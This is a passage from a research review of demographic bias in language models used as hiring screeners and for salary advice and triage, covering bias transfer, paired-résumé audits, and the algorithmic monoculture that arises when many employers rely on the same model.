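| Socio-economic status | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.98 |
| Physical appearance | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 |
| Nationality | 0.42 |

The highest of these correlations are less informative than they look. The team calculated each one across the groups in a category and five repeated runs, and age has only two groups, old and not old. If the runs give similar results, the points form two clusters and a straight line will always pass close to both, so the correlation is near 1 or −1 whatever the size of the bias. A value of 0.98 for age therefore shows little more than that the model was biased in the same direction in both tests.

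The study presents only categories with statistically significant results, which do not include race. It is also unclear which model produced the figures, since the appendix names Llama 3 8B in one place and Mistral 7B in another. The evidence for transfer under prompting is much stronger for gender and occupations than for anything else.

### Why the studies disagree

Fine-tuning changes the weights and adds new data that may contain the same stereotypes, whereas prompting does neither. *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* (2024) therefore argues that researchers should discuss the two separately. With a fixed prompt that does not mention sex, a consistent difference between "he" and "she" has to come from what the model has learned. Likewise, if the logistics company's prompt does not mention names and the score consistently falls when only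 the name changes, the model must have learned to treat the names differently.

Still, changes to the weights cannot explain everything. Jin and colleagues tried freezing most of the corrected model during the second round of training, which should have preserved the correction. Freezing lowered the bias score from 12.2 to 7.8 when the final dataset was Gab, but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 when the final dataset was Stormfront. They suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task, so it relies on crude cues such as the mention of a group.

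The choice of tests probably explains another part of the disagreement. Cao and colleagues found low correlations partly because their tests measured different things. Sivakumar and colleagues solved this problem by using one measure, but they also used the same sentences for both measurements, which *Choose Your Lenses* had warned about. A model that picks "farmer" when it continues a sentence will probably pick "farmer" when the same sentence has answer options below it. In Mistral 7B, the team found that the parts of the network that link pronouns to occupations behaved almost identically in the two settings. This helps explain the high correlations, but reading résumés differs from continuing a sentence much more than answering a multiple-choice question about that sentence does.

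The models also differ. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill gaps in sentences, and the larger version of RoBERTa has 355 million weights. The models in the prompting study learned to predict the next word and are up to 200 times as large as that version. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that this may affect how they perpetuate bias. But the models that Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned also predict the next word, and removing most of their intrinsic bias had mostly small effects. The method of adaptation therefore seems to matter more than the type of model, although no study here has applied both methods to the same models and task.

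Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that fairer pretrained models are the most direct way to reduce bias transfer, though they make no causal claim. Their results make this plausible for prompted applications, but they did not test it by changing a model's intrinsic bias and checking whether its answers to prompts became fairer. Arzaghi and colleagues did run this kind of test for fine-tuning.

### When one model is built from another

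Fine-tuning can also leave a bias in place because the new data are unrelated to it. For example, reward models inherited different values from Llama and Gemma. Similarly, when Steed and colleagues deleted all comments that mentioned certain groups, RoBERTa's existing bias against the word "gay" remained because the data had no new information about the word.

The clinic company's model could inherit bias in the same way. A few thousand notes with summaries may teach it a lot about how doctors describe chest pain in men and women, including any habits that put women at a disadvantage. If hardly any of the notes are about patients who speak halting English, how the model treats those patients will depend mostly on what the foundation model learned before the company received it.

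## What discrimination do tests find when models are put to use?

Outsiders usually test how a model treats job applicants with a paired-résumé audit like Gao and colleagues', in which the résumés differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the name. The audits published in 2026 mostly find small gaps between groups, which can grow, vanish or reverse depending on the occupation, the question put to the model and how the applicant's group is indicated.

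### When one model writes and another judges

Applicants use language models too, so one model may write a résumé that another then scores. *Automating inequality?*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in November 2026, tested both the writing and the scoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and assigned the applicant's gender at random in the prompt. The models included GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B.

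*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender and trained a classifier on the remaining text. It identified the intended gender 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between two equally common answers.

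The models also scored the applicants. In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. In occupations where women hold more than 80%, they scored higher by about the same amount. Across all 98 occupations, the gap was close to zero.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this explains why earlier studies contradicted each other, since opposite effects cancel out when averaged. He adds that an AI can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. That slightly overstates the problem, because occupations with a more even mix of men and women presumably have little or no gap. But a woman who loses a job as an electrician isn't helped by another woman's advantage in nursing, and both effects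 steer people towards work that their own sex already dominates. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) also found, using synthetic CVs in Mexico, that the direction of the gender gap depended on the occupation.

To see how bias passes from the writer to the judge, suppose a model writes one résumé for a woman and one for a man with the same background. The screener gives hers 70 points and his 72. If the researchers relabel her résumé as a man's and change nothing else, it gets 71. The gap then has two parts:

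total gap = label effect + wording effect = (70 − 71) + (71 − 72) = −2.

These scores are invented, but the study separated the two effects in this way and found both. The models scored the same document differently when its gender label changed, and the wording a model had chosen for women or men also affected the score. If the logistics company hides applicants' names, it removes the effect of the label but not the effect of the wording.

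In a simulated selection, women in the occupations with the fewest women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screen. A gap of this size is more serious when fewer people pass. If 50% of men and 45.2% of women pass, the impact ratio is 0.90. If 15% of men and 10.2% of women pass, it is 0.68, well below four-fifths.

The models also recommended salaries. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, they recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In the occupations with the widest real pay gaps, the difference reached about $186. When a name was the only clue to gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 tended to recommend more.

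Giving the models more detail about an applicant's education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped but did not remove the bias in scoring. Telling the models to be gender-neutral changed little. According to Carrasco Farré, telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, several times the gap it was supposed to close.

The team had registered its plan in advance in Elass's *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024). In December 2024, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) presented results from older models under the same title. They reported discrimination against women, which increased when models both wrote and screened the applications. The average gap near zero therefore appears only in the later results, but the stronger effect in male-dominated occupations appears in both.

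Writing a CV without AI doesn't necessarily protect an applicant from biased scoring. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two commercial recruitment platforms, found that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, even though the AI-written ones lacked obvious information.

### Does the wording alone make a difference?

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, offer separate evidence on the two effects. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public collection and made twelve versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and a few descriptive phrases, but kept the same work history, education and skills. For example, one applicant was "Mrs. Emily Walker", an "understanding" professional, and another was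 "Mr. Ryan Allen", a "technical" one.

Five models read every version, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini acting as a regular recruiter, the difference was $899.

The team tested four of the models on 300 of the résumés, varying the identity details and the descriptive phrases separately. Masculine phrases raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role. Where the effect of these identity details was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

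The phrases came from lists that a language model generated and no human raters checked, so their exact contribution depends on how strongly those lists exaggerate the way people describe women and men. The PNAS study partly addresses this problem because its models selected the stereotyped wording themselves.

### How much the test itself matters

In a benchmark on charitable aid, Lukk (2026) found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some minorities when they ranked them side by side. If that happened everywhere, many disagreements between audits would come from the form of the question. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested this idea in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which emergency patients need help first).

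The researchers took 12 profiles in each field and gave each profile 40 names, five for each combination of gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 40,726 requests in all. The models rated single profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates.

The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Black-named applicants were rated 0.047 points higher than White-named ones, about half the advantage in the charity study. The gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

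A result of "no difference" is only informative if the test could have detected one, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They recovered 0.48 from a planted gap of 0.50, but only 0.08 from a gap of 0.10, with a margin of error that included zero. For hiring, they collected more rankings and could rule out a penalty as large as the biggest in the charity study, but they could not rule out a penalty of that size for lending or triage.

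A candidate's place in the list mattered at least as much as the name. The first of four candidates ranked 0.11 positions higher than merit explained, an effect of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of group membership. The difference between the two effects is within the margin of error. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) and *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) also found that the order of applicants affects how models compare them. If a company lists applicants alphabetically, this can favour groups whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet, even if the model does not use group membership.

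The models nearly always identified an obvious audit as an audit. When four candidates differed only in name, the models ranked all four equal every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may just be the natural answer to otherwise identical profiles rather than a sign of a hidden racial preference. Vohra and Ravikiran got their ranking results from sets in which the candidates' qualifications also varied.

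With reworded instructions, the score difference between Black-named applicants and the other group was only 0.01 points on applications that both groups shared. The researchers nearly misread this result because Black-named applicants seemed to do 0.32 points worse overall. In that part of the experiment, the groups had been paired with different applications, and some of those were weaker.

Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 résumés, asking for assessments in six ways, from a yes-or-no answer to a ranked list. They found little or no bias based on names associated with race or ethnicity, or on Indian surnames associated with legally protected castes. Numerical scores generally captured real differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did. These results give the logistics company a reason to keep scoring résumés one at a time.

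These mostly null results do not contradict the PNAS study. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged over their 12 hiring profiles, and a similar average in the PNAS study would also have been near zero. They also used only names, while the PNAS researchers usually stated the applicant's gender outright and let the models write the résumés.

### The wording of the job advertisement

Most audits vary the applicant but keep the job fixed. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, also varied the job advertisement. They tested six models with 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Each model acted as a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate whose profile stated their gender or race.

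The gender test used 40 advertisements, each with either words such as "competitive" and "decisive" or words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". For race, the team wrote 20 pairs of advertisements, each pair with the same job title. One advertisement in each pair promised equal opportunity, while the other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style".

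The study measures effects with a rank correlation, which is 0 when neither of two sets of scores tends to be higher and 1 when every score in one set exceeds every score in the other. The competitive wording lowered women's scores, with an effect of 0.31. The "cultural fit" wording lowered the scores of candidates who were not White, with effects between 0.65 and 0.76. The models also expressed less interest in those jobs when they played non-White job seekers.

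The gender result is hard to attribute to the wording because the job titles changed with it. The competitive advertisements were for posts such as regional director, and the supportive ones were for posts such as patient care coordinator. The models may have been matching women to occupations, much as in the PNAS study. The race test does not have this problem, but some of its inclusive advertisements welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, so part of the difference may come from models following that invitation.

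The profiles also stated each candidate's race, which real ones seldom do. After removing these labels, the team concluded that they were the main cause of the bias. The large effects are therefore evidence about small models that have been told a person's race, but weak evidence about a screener that sees only a name. Still, they show that an employer can influence how a model treats race and sex through the job advertisement, without ever mentioning either to the model.

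### Medicine, images and dialect

In the triage part of Vohra and Ravikiran's test, the models read descriptions of emergency patients and recommended escalation for 36% of them. The patient's name made no detectable difference to the ratings, decisions or rankings. This is mildly reassuring for a clinic, but this part of the test was the least sensitive and could have missed a penalty of up to about 0.23 places in a ranking of four. It also used only 12 cases, all synthetic, and changed only the name, so it could not detect errors that depend on how patients describe their symptoms.

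There is evidence of dialect bias in a more ordinary service, answering questions. Elle measured a loss of accuracy for African American English that amounts to about three more wrong answers in every hundred questions. A speaker of the dialect would not have the answers to the same questions in standard English for comparison.

Image generators put the skew that Girrbach and colleagues linked to the training pictures directly in front of the user. A person who asks for a few pictures has little chance of noticing. If a generator draws a woman for 80% of requests for a nurse, four independent pictures will all show women with a probability of

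0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

Two in five users would see no male nurse, and someone who uses the pictures in a brochure passes the pattern on to its readers. This is a representational harm. Nobody directly loses a job because of it, and an impact ratio cannot measure it.

### Does a model favour the same group in every use?

Some models appear in more than one study, so their results can be roughly compared. GPT-3.5 favoured men both in Gao and colleagues' interview decisions and in Keita and colleagues' salary estimates. GPT-4o-mini accepted women for interviews more often than men but estimated higher salaries for men. Llama 3.3 70B also slightly favoured women for interviews, but in the PNAS study it was one of the five models that recommended lower pay for women in occupations with wide pay gaps, even when only the name revealed the gender.

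The comparison has weaknesses. Keita and colleagues' male and female versions differed in their descriptive phrases, so GPT-4o-mini's change of direction may come from those phrases rather than the task. The studies also used different résumés and prompts. But other results point the same way. Keita and colleagues cite a study of three tasks that found the most bias in salary negotiation advice and negligible bias in benchmark answers. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports on a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses, in which the same candidate got different salary advice depending on gender.

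One reason may be that a request for a salary figure is ambiguous. Women earn less than men on average, so a lower figure for a woman can be an accurate forecast of what an employer will pay. But if the figure is used as advice on what to ask for, it could help keep women's pay low, because an applicant may take it for an objective valuation. A gender gap in interview decisions can't be justified as a forecast in this way. Post-training may also have covered hiring decisions more thoroughly than pay, though none of these studies tested that.

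Even within one task, a model can show more bias in one output than in another. Keita and colleagues asked each model to suggest both suitable jobs and a salary. GPT-4o-mini's top-five job lists for the male and female versions of a résumé typically shared only two or three titles, but overall the male lists leaned only slightly towards management. A company that checked only the job lists would have found little wrong, even though the model suggested lower salaries for women.

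### From a test score to a hiring decision

A controlled audit can establish that a name or a phrase changed a model's output, because everything else stayed the same. A company's own records rarely can. Suppose the logistics company again has 200 male and 200 female applicants, and about half of each group get interviews. Chance alone typically moves the gap between the two rates by

√(0.25 ÷ 200 + 0.25 ÷ 200) = 0.05,

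or 5 percentage points. A real gap of 4.8 points would be lost in this noise. An auditor can submit 20,000 applications for each group, which reduces the figure to half a point.

An audit that gives both applicants in a pair the same work history cannot detect a rule that marks down career gaps, however many women the rule excludes. A screener could therefore pass even a perfect paired-résumé audit and still have an adverse impact. Detecting this impact requires comparing selection rates among real applicants, or at least letting the résumés differ as real ones do.

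Randomness may explain some of the mismatched pairs in Gao and colleagues' test, and it also occurs in commercial products. Privacy International submitted the same CV to the same platform more than once and got different results. Such variation averages out over thousands of pairs.

Audits that use minimal prompts may also miss bias that appears in more realistic settings, so a null result from one is weak evidence about a screener with a long prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. Keita and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which simple instructions against bias failed once the prompts contained realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. By comparison, distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 points in another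 study Keita and colleagues cite, a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications to human employers.

In many companies a person makes the final choice. How much this helps depends on how often that person goes against the model's advice. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025), in which 528 people screened résumés using simulated AI recommendations biased toward some races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

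Suppose the logistics company's model recommends 50% of men and 45.2% of women, and a recruiter follows it in 90% of cases and treats men and women equally in the rest. The final gap is then

0.9 × 4.8 ≈ 4.3 percentage points.

If the recruiter followed the advice only half the time, the gap would be 2.4 points. But recruiters have their own biases, which could widen the gap. The calculation also assumes that the recruiter reads every application. If the software forwards only those above the cut-off, the recruiter never sees the rest and can't correct those rejections.

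## What changes when many decision-makers rely on the same model?

An applicant whom one recruiter undervalues can try another company, where a recruiter with different prejudices will read the résumé. But if that company built its screener on the same foundation model as the logistics company, the screener may repeat the same mistake.

Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened it to include systems that are similar because they share components, such as training data or a foundation model. They fear outcome homogenization, their term for the same people or groups getting bad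 outcomes from every decision-maker.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan studied how well employers hire, rather than whether they discriminate. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every applicant has a true value, but the firms see only an imperfect ranking. Each firm can use its own recruiter, who ranks the applicants independently of the other firm's recruiter, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available.

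The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm must do better when its competitor ranks applicants less accurately. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, if both conditions hold, then for recruiters of any given accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by adopting, whatever the other firm does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it.

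In an invented example, three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to any employer. A recruiter finds the true order half the time and otherwise ranks them at random, while the algorithm finds the true order 53% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 1.271 | 1.262 |
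| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.295 | 1.265 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 1.265, although they would have got 1.271 with their own recruiters. When the algorithm overlooks the best applicant, the second firm works from the same mistaken list, whereas a second recruiter might have noticed that person.

The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better than the recruiters. At 60% accuracy, both firms would get 1.3 by using it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large such losses can be in a related hiring market and concludes that there is no grave risk to overall welfare. But some people can still do very badly when overall welfare is high.

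### Why repeated rejection is a different harm

Kleinberg and Raghavan also mention that a shared algorithm could lock some applicants out of the market. Creel and Hellman (2022) build a philosophical argument around this worry in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They begin with a hiring manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. They argue that this arbitrary rule does not normally wrong the people it excludes, because an employer has no general duty to applicants to choose sensibly. When an arbitrary decision does wrong someone, they think it does so by violating some other right. For example, an applicant who relied on the criteria in a job advertisement may have a claim to be judged by them.

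Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when one algorithm replaces a thousand hiring managers. Each manager had their own criteria, some good, some prejudiced and some merely odd, so a person rejected by one could still be hired by another. When a single algorithm makes all these decisions, anyone it misjudges may lose access to much of the job market. Creel and Hellman argue that excluding someone on this scale requires a justification, and that an arbitrary rule provides none. Because they think the wrong lies in repeating the same decision, they recommend making the decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness to the algorithm, rather than trying to make each one less arbitrary.

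This harm can occur even if a system passes the usual tests for discrimination. Suppose three employers use the same screener, which rejects 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but the same 80 people get no interview at any of the three companies.

### Measuring how often the same people fail

To measure this, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues compare the share of people who fail everywhere with the share that chance would produce:

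homogenization = observed rate of failing everywhere ÷ product of the separate failure rates.

If three employers each reject 40% of applicants and their decisions are unrelated, the share whom all three reject is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

If the three make identical decisions, they all reject the same 40% of people, and the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.064 = 6.25. A ratio of 1 means that all three reject the same person as often as expected by chance.

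The ratio's highest possible value depends on the rejection rates. If each of the three employers rejected only 10% of applicants and they all made identical decisions, the ratio would be 100. A high ratio also doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Suppose 20% of applicants lack a forklift licence that all three jobs require, and each employer independently rejects a quarter of the rest. Each still rejects 40% overall, but 21% of applicants are rejected by all three and the ratio is 3.3, even though the only thing the employers share is a sound requirement.

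A version for groups uses each group's failure rate instead of individual outcomes, and it helps explain why a shared bias can do more harm than separate biases of the same size. For example, suppose groups A and B are equally large, and three employers each reject 60% of one group and 20% of the other. Within each group, the employers' decisions are independent of one another.

| | Group A rejected everywhere | Group B rejected everywhere | Ratio |
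|---|---|---|---|
| All three employers disfavour A | 21.6% | 0.8% | 1.75 |
| Two disfavour A and one disfavours B | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.75 |

Every employer is equally biased in both rows, and an audit of any one of them would find the same impact ratio of 0.5. But members of group A are only a third as likely to be left without an interview when one employer favors them as when every employer favors the other group. If all the employers use the same model, they all favor the same group, so the group it disfavors has no such employer to apply to.

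### Sharing data and sharing models

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues then tested whether sharing components makes outcomes more alike. They first tested shared training data, using small classifiers and three datasets common in fairness research. For instance, the classifiers used US census records to predict whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. A person failed everywhere if every classifier made a wrong prediction about them.

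In one condition, the classifiers for the different tasks all learned from the same people's records. In the other, each classifier learned from the records of different people in the same dataset. Sharing records generally raised homogenization, with some exceptions. On the German credit data, accuracy was nearly identical in the two conditions, so checking each classifier's accuracy separately would not have revealed the difference in homogenization.

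The effect in the census data was clearer for individuals than for racial groups, whose ratios stayed near 1. The results therefore support Creel and Hellman's concern about unlucky individuals better than they support a claim of racial discrimination.

The experiments with foundation models gave mixed results. For images, the team trained classifiers on two tasks, detecting earrings and detecting necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They compared classifiers trained from scratch with classifiers built on CLIP, the model that links pictures and captions. In some of the CLIP-based versions, they left CLIP's weights unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. In others, they fine-tuned all the weights.

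The researchers expected the failures of the classifiers trained from scratch to overlap the least, but they overlapped the most. Among the classifiers built on CLIP, failures overlapped more in those that left its weights unchanged than in those that fine-tuned them. The researchers suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training protected the others from this. A shared foundation model may therefore replace one source of common errors with a milder one.

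For text, they adapted RoBERTa to four tasks, including sorting film reviews and news articles. Leaving the weights unchanged again gave the most homogeneous failures. A third method, which leaves 99.92% of the weights unchanged, gave about the same homogenization as fine-tuning all of them. So the number of weights two applications share is a poor guide to how similar their failures will be.

As with bias transfer, much depends on how the model is adapted. Prompting also leaves the weights unchanged, which suggests that prompted applications could have much in common, but the study did not test prompting. Because the text tasks used different documents, the team could compare how the classifiers treated texts about men and women, but not whether they failed the same individuals.

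### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real decisions, uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

These screeners were small classifiers, not foundation models. Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The study treats these as rejections,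 which is reasonable given that a position attracted about 2,400 applications. However, employers made the final decisions, and the researchers could not see them.

Averaged over all positions, the system looked acceptable. It recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from White people, an impact ratio of 0.90. The picture changed when the team examined each position separately and counted those that failed the four-fifths rule by a statistically significant margin:

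| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |

If each group had been recommended for those positions at the same rate as the most favoured one, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. As in the PNAS study of occupations, the average hid gaps in particular jobs. These gaps remained even though the company tries to remove bias from every classifier it builds. The true numbers may be higher, since about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the team left out positions with too few who did.

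The study also measured how often people failed everywhere. Among those who applied to four positions, pymetrics recommended 10% for none of them. At the average rejection rate, unrelated decisions would have produced about

0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

This comparison is rough, because some positions reject more people than others. The team's calculation used each position's rejection rate, and the observed figure was still significantly higher than the calculated one for every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, received no recommendation. Most applicants (84%) applied just once.

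The decisions agreed partly because employers at different companies used the same classifier in 42 cases, but few applicants met the same one twice. More often, different classifiers received the same input. The company stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so an applicant who had played badly once took the same results to the next employer.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues also looked for this pattern in the field experiment that sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. The share of applicants whom every firm ignored was about what unrelated decisions would produce. The researchers conclude that the excess they found in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor. But the comparison probably exaggerates the contrast, because the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants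 differ in ability, and even recruiters who had never met would often agree about the weakest. The pymetrics data include no independent measure of ability, so nobody can tell how many of the people who failed everywhere were misjudged.

Since the classifiers always give the same answer to the same input, the team could also calculate what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. Of the 495 classifiers, at least 52 recommended each of the 939 applicants. Because nobody applies for every job, the team also limited each person to positions linked through shared applicants to the ones they had really applied for. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been unrelated.

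The study shows that screeners from one source can reject the same people at many employers, but it supports the claim about foundation models only by analogy. Two companies that prompt the same language model use exactly the same weights, which makes this case more worrying in one respect. It is also less worrying because a résumé contains more information than a set of game scores, and each company adds its own job description and instructions.

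### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Employers could try to avoid a monoculture by choosing models from different developers. This would help less if the models resemble one another, and several studies suggest that they do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer did so in 99.87% of the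 cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

Picking at random is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would often choose the same ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar agreement in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. But the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any data. The correlations also don't directly measure bias against groups of people.

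Kim and colleagues came closer to the logistics company's situation by having 20 language models from five companies rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. They then simulated a market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job:

| How firms choose | Applicants whom no firm interviews |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.3% |
| With a variety of language models | about 20% |
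| All with the same language model | 75% |

If 20 firms each turned away three quarters of applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would be rejected by all of them (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). If the firms were identical, they would all turn away the same three quarters. Using a variety of models prevents most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but 20% of applicants are still rejected by every firm. Some of these applicants presumably had résumés that did not suit the job, and no firm should have interviewed them.

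Neither experiment shows whether the models share a bias against particular groups. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested this with ten models from ten developers, including Google, Alibaba, IBM and Mistral, using a version of each from before post-training and one from after. The models read a vacancy and two applicant profiles and chose one applicant to interview. The researchers varied one of the profiles, using names to signal race and sex and the year of graduation to signal age, and repeated each choice 20 times.

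They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more often than not. If each model had independently favored either candidate with equal probability, this would have happened to about 1% of applicants. It happened to 5.6% before the models were post-trained and 17.3% afterwards, so post-training made models from different developers considerably more alike.

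Most of the increase had little to do with demographic bias. After post-training, the models' choices depended more on qualifications, and their judgments of who was better qualified became more similar. On average, the correlation between two models' choices rose by 0.377 after removing the effects of race, sex and age, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by 0.092. When nine models all prefer another candidate to an applicant, the reason may simply be that the applicant is less qualified.

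The models did share a bias against older applicants. On average, post-training lowered the chance that a model chose an applicant aged 45 to 58 over the alternative by 3.6 percentage points, relative to the change for those aged 22 to 35. Eight of the ten models showed this shift. After post-training, 20.1% of older applicants were systemically excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Part of the gap may come from the design of the test, because the older version of a profile listed the same career as the younger one, which a model might treat as slow progress. Both before and after post-training, the models mostly favoured Black and female applicants, as the newer models did in Gao and colleagues' study.

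These ten developers each trained their own models, yet a similar age bias emerged in most of them, which suggests that a shared bias need not come from a shared model. In OLMo, the only one of these families with public checkpoints from within post-training, the bias appeared when the model learned from written examples. Bone and colleagues point out that developers often use the same public datasets for this stage, but they did not test whether those datasets caused the bias. If the datasets did cause it, switching developers would give an employer little protection.

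### The case for sharing a model

Raghavan, who helped raise this worry, has since criticized it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a shared algorithm does not necessarily exclude more people. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, however many algorithms the employers use. A person rejected by one firm will not necessarily be rejected by the next, either. Once the top-ranked candidate has taken the first firm's job, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list.

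This reply applies to jobs more than to interviews. If the logistics company and its competitors all interview only people who score seven or more, a shared model can leave the same people with no interviews, while a mix of models would get more of them an interview. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that an extra interview is worth much to someone who still doesn't get a job. They also note that comparing the two cases with a fixed hiring cut-off assumes there are more jobs when employers use different algorithms.

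When Kim and colleagues simulated jobs instead of interviews, they found that sharing one model had some advantages for applicants. The people who got jobs were more likely to get the ones they wanted, because several firms made them offers. Sending many applications also mattered less. When firms chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. This helps people who lack the time to send dozens of applications. But firms were least successful at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory would suggest.

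A shared algorithm could change who goes without a job, even if the number of people without jobs stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan show that the effect on groups depends on how biased the available algorithms are assumed to be. If every algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that a whole group will be left out, while using several gives each group a chance. If no algorithm is that extreme, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but an unlucky combination of different ones still could. They consider neither assumption obviously more realistic. Their cases concern the exclusion of every member of a group, but discrimination usually lowers people's chances without excluding the whole group. The effect of sharing a model then depends mainly on whether the alternatives would have different biases. Bone and colleagues' results suggest that other language models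 often would not differ in their age bias.

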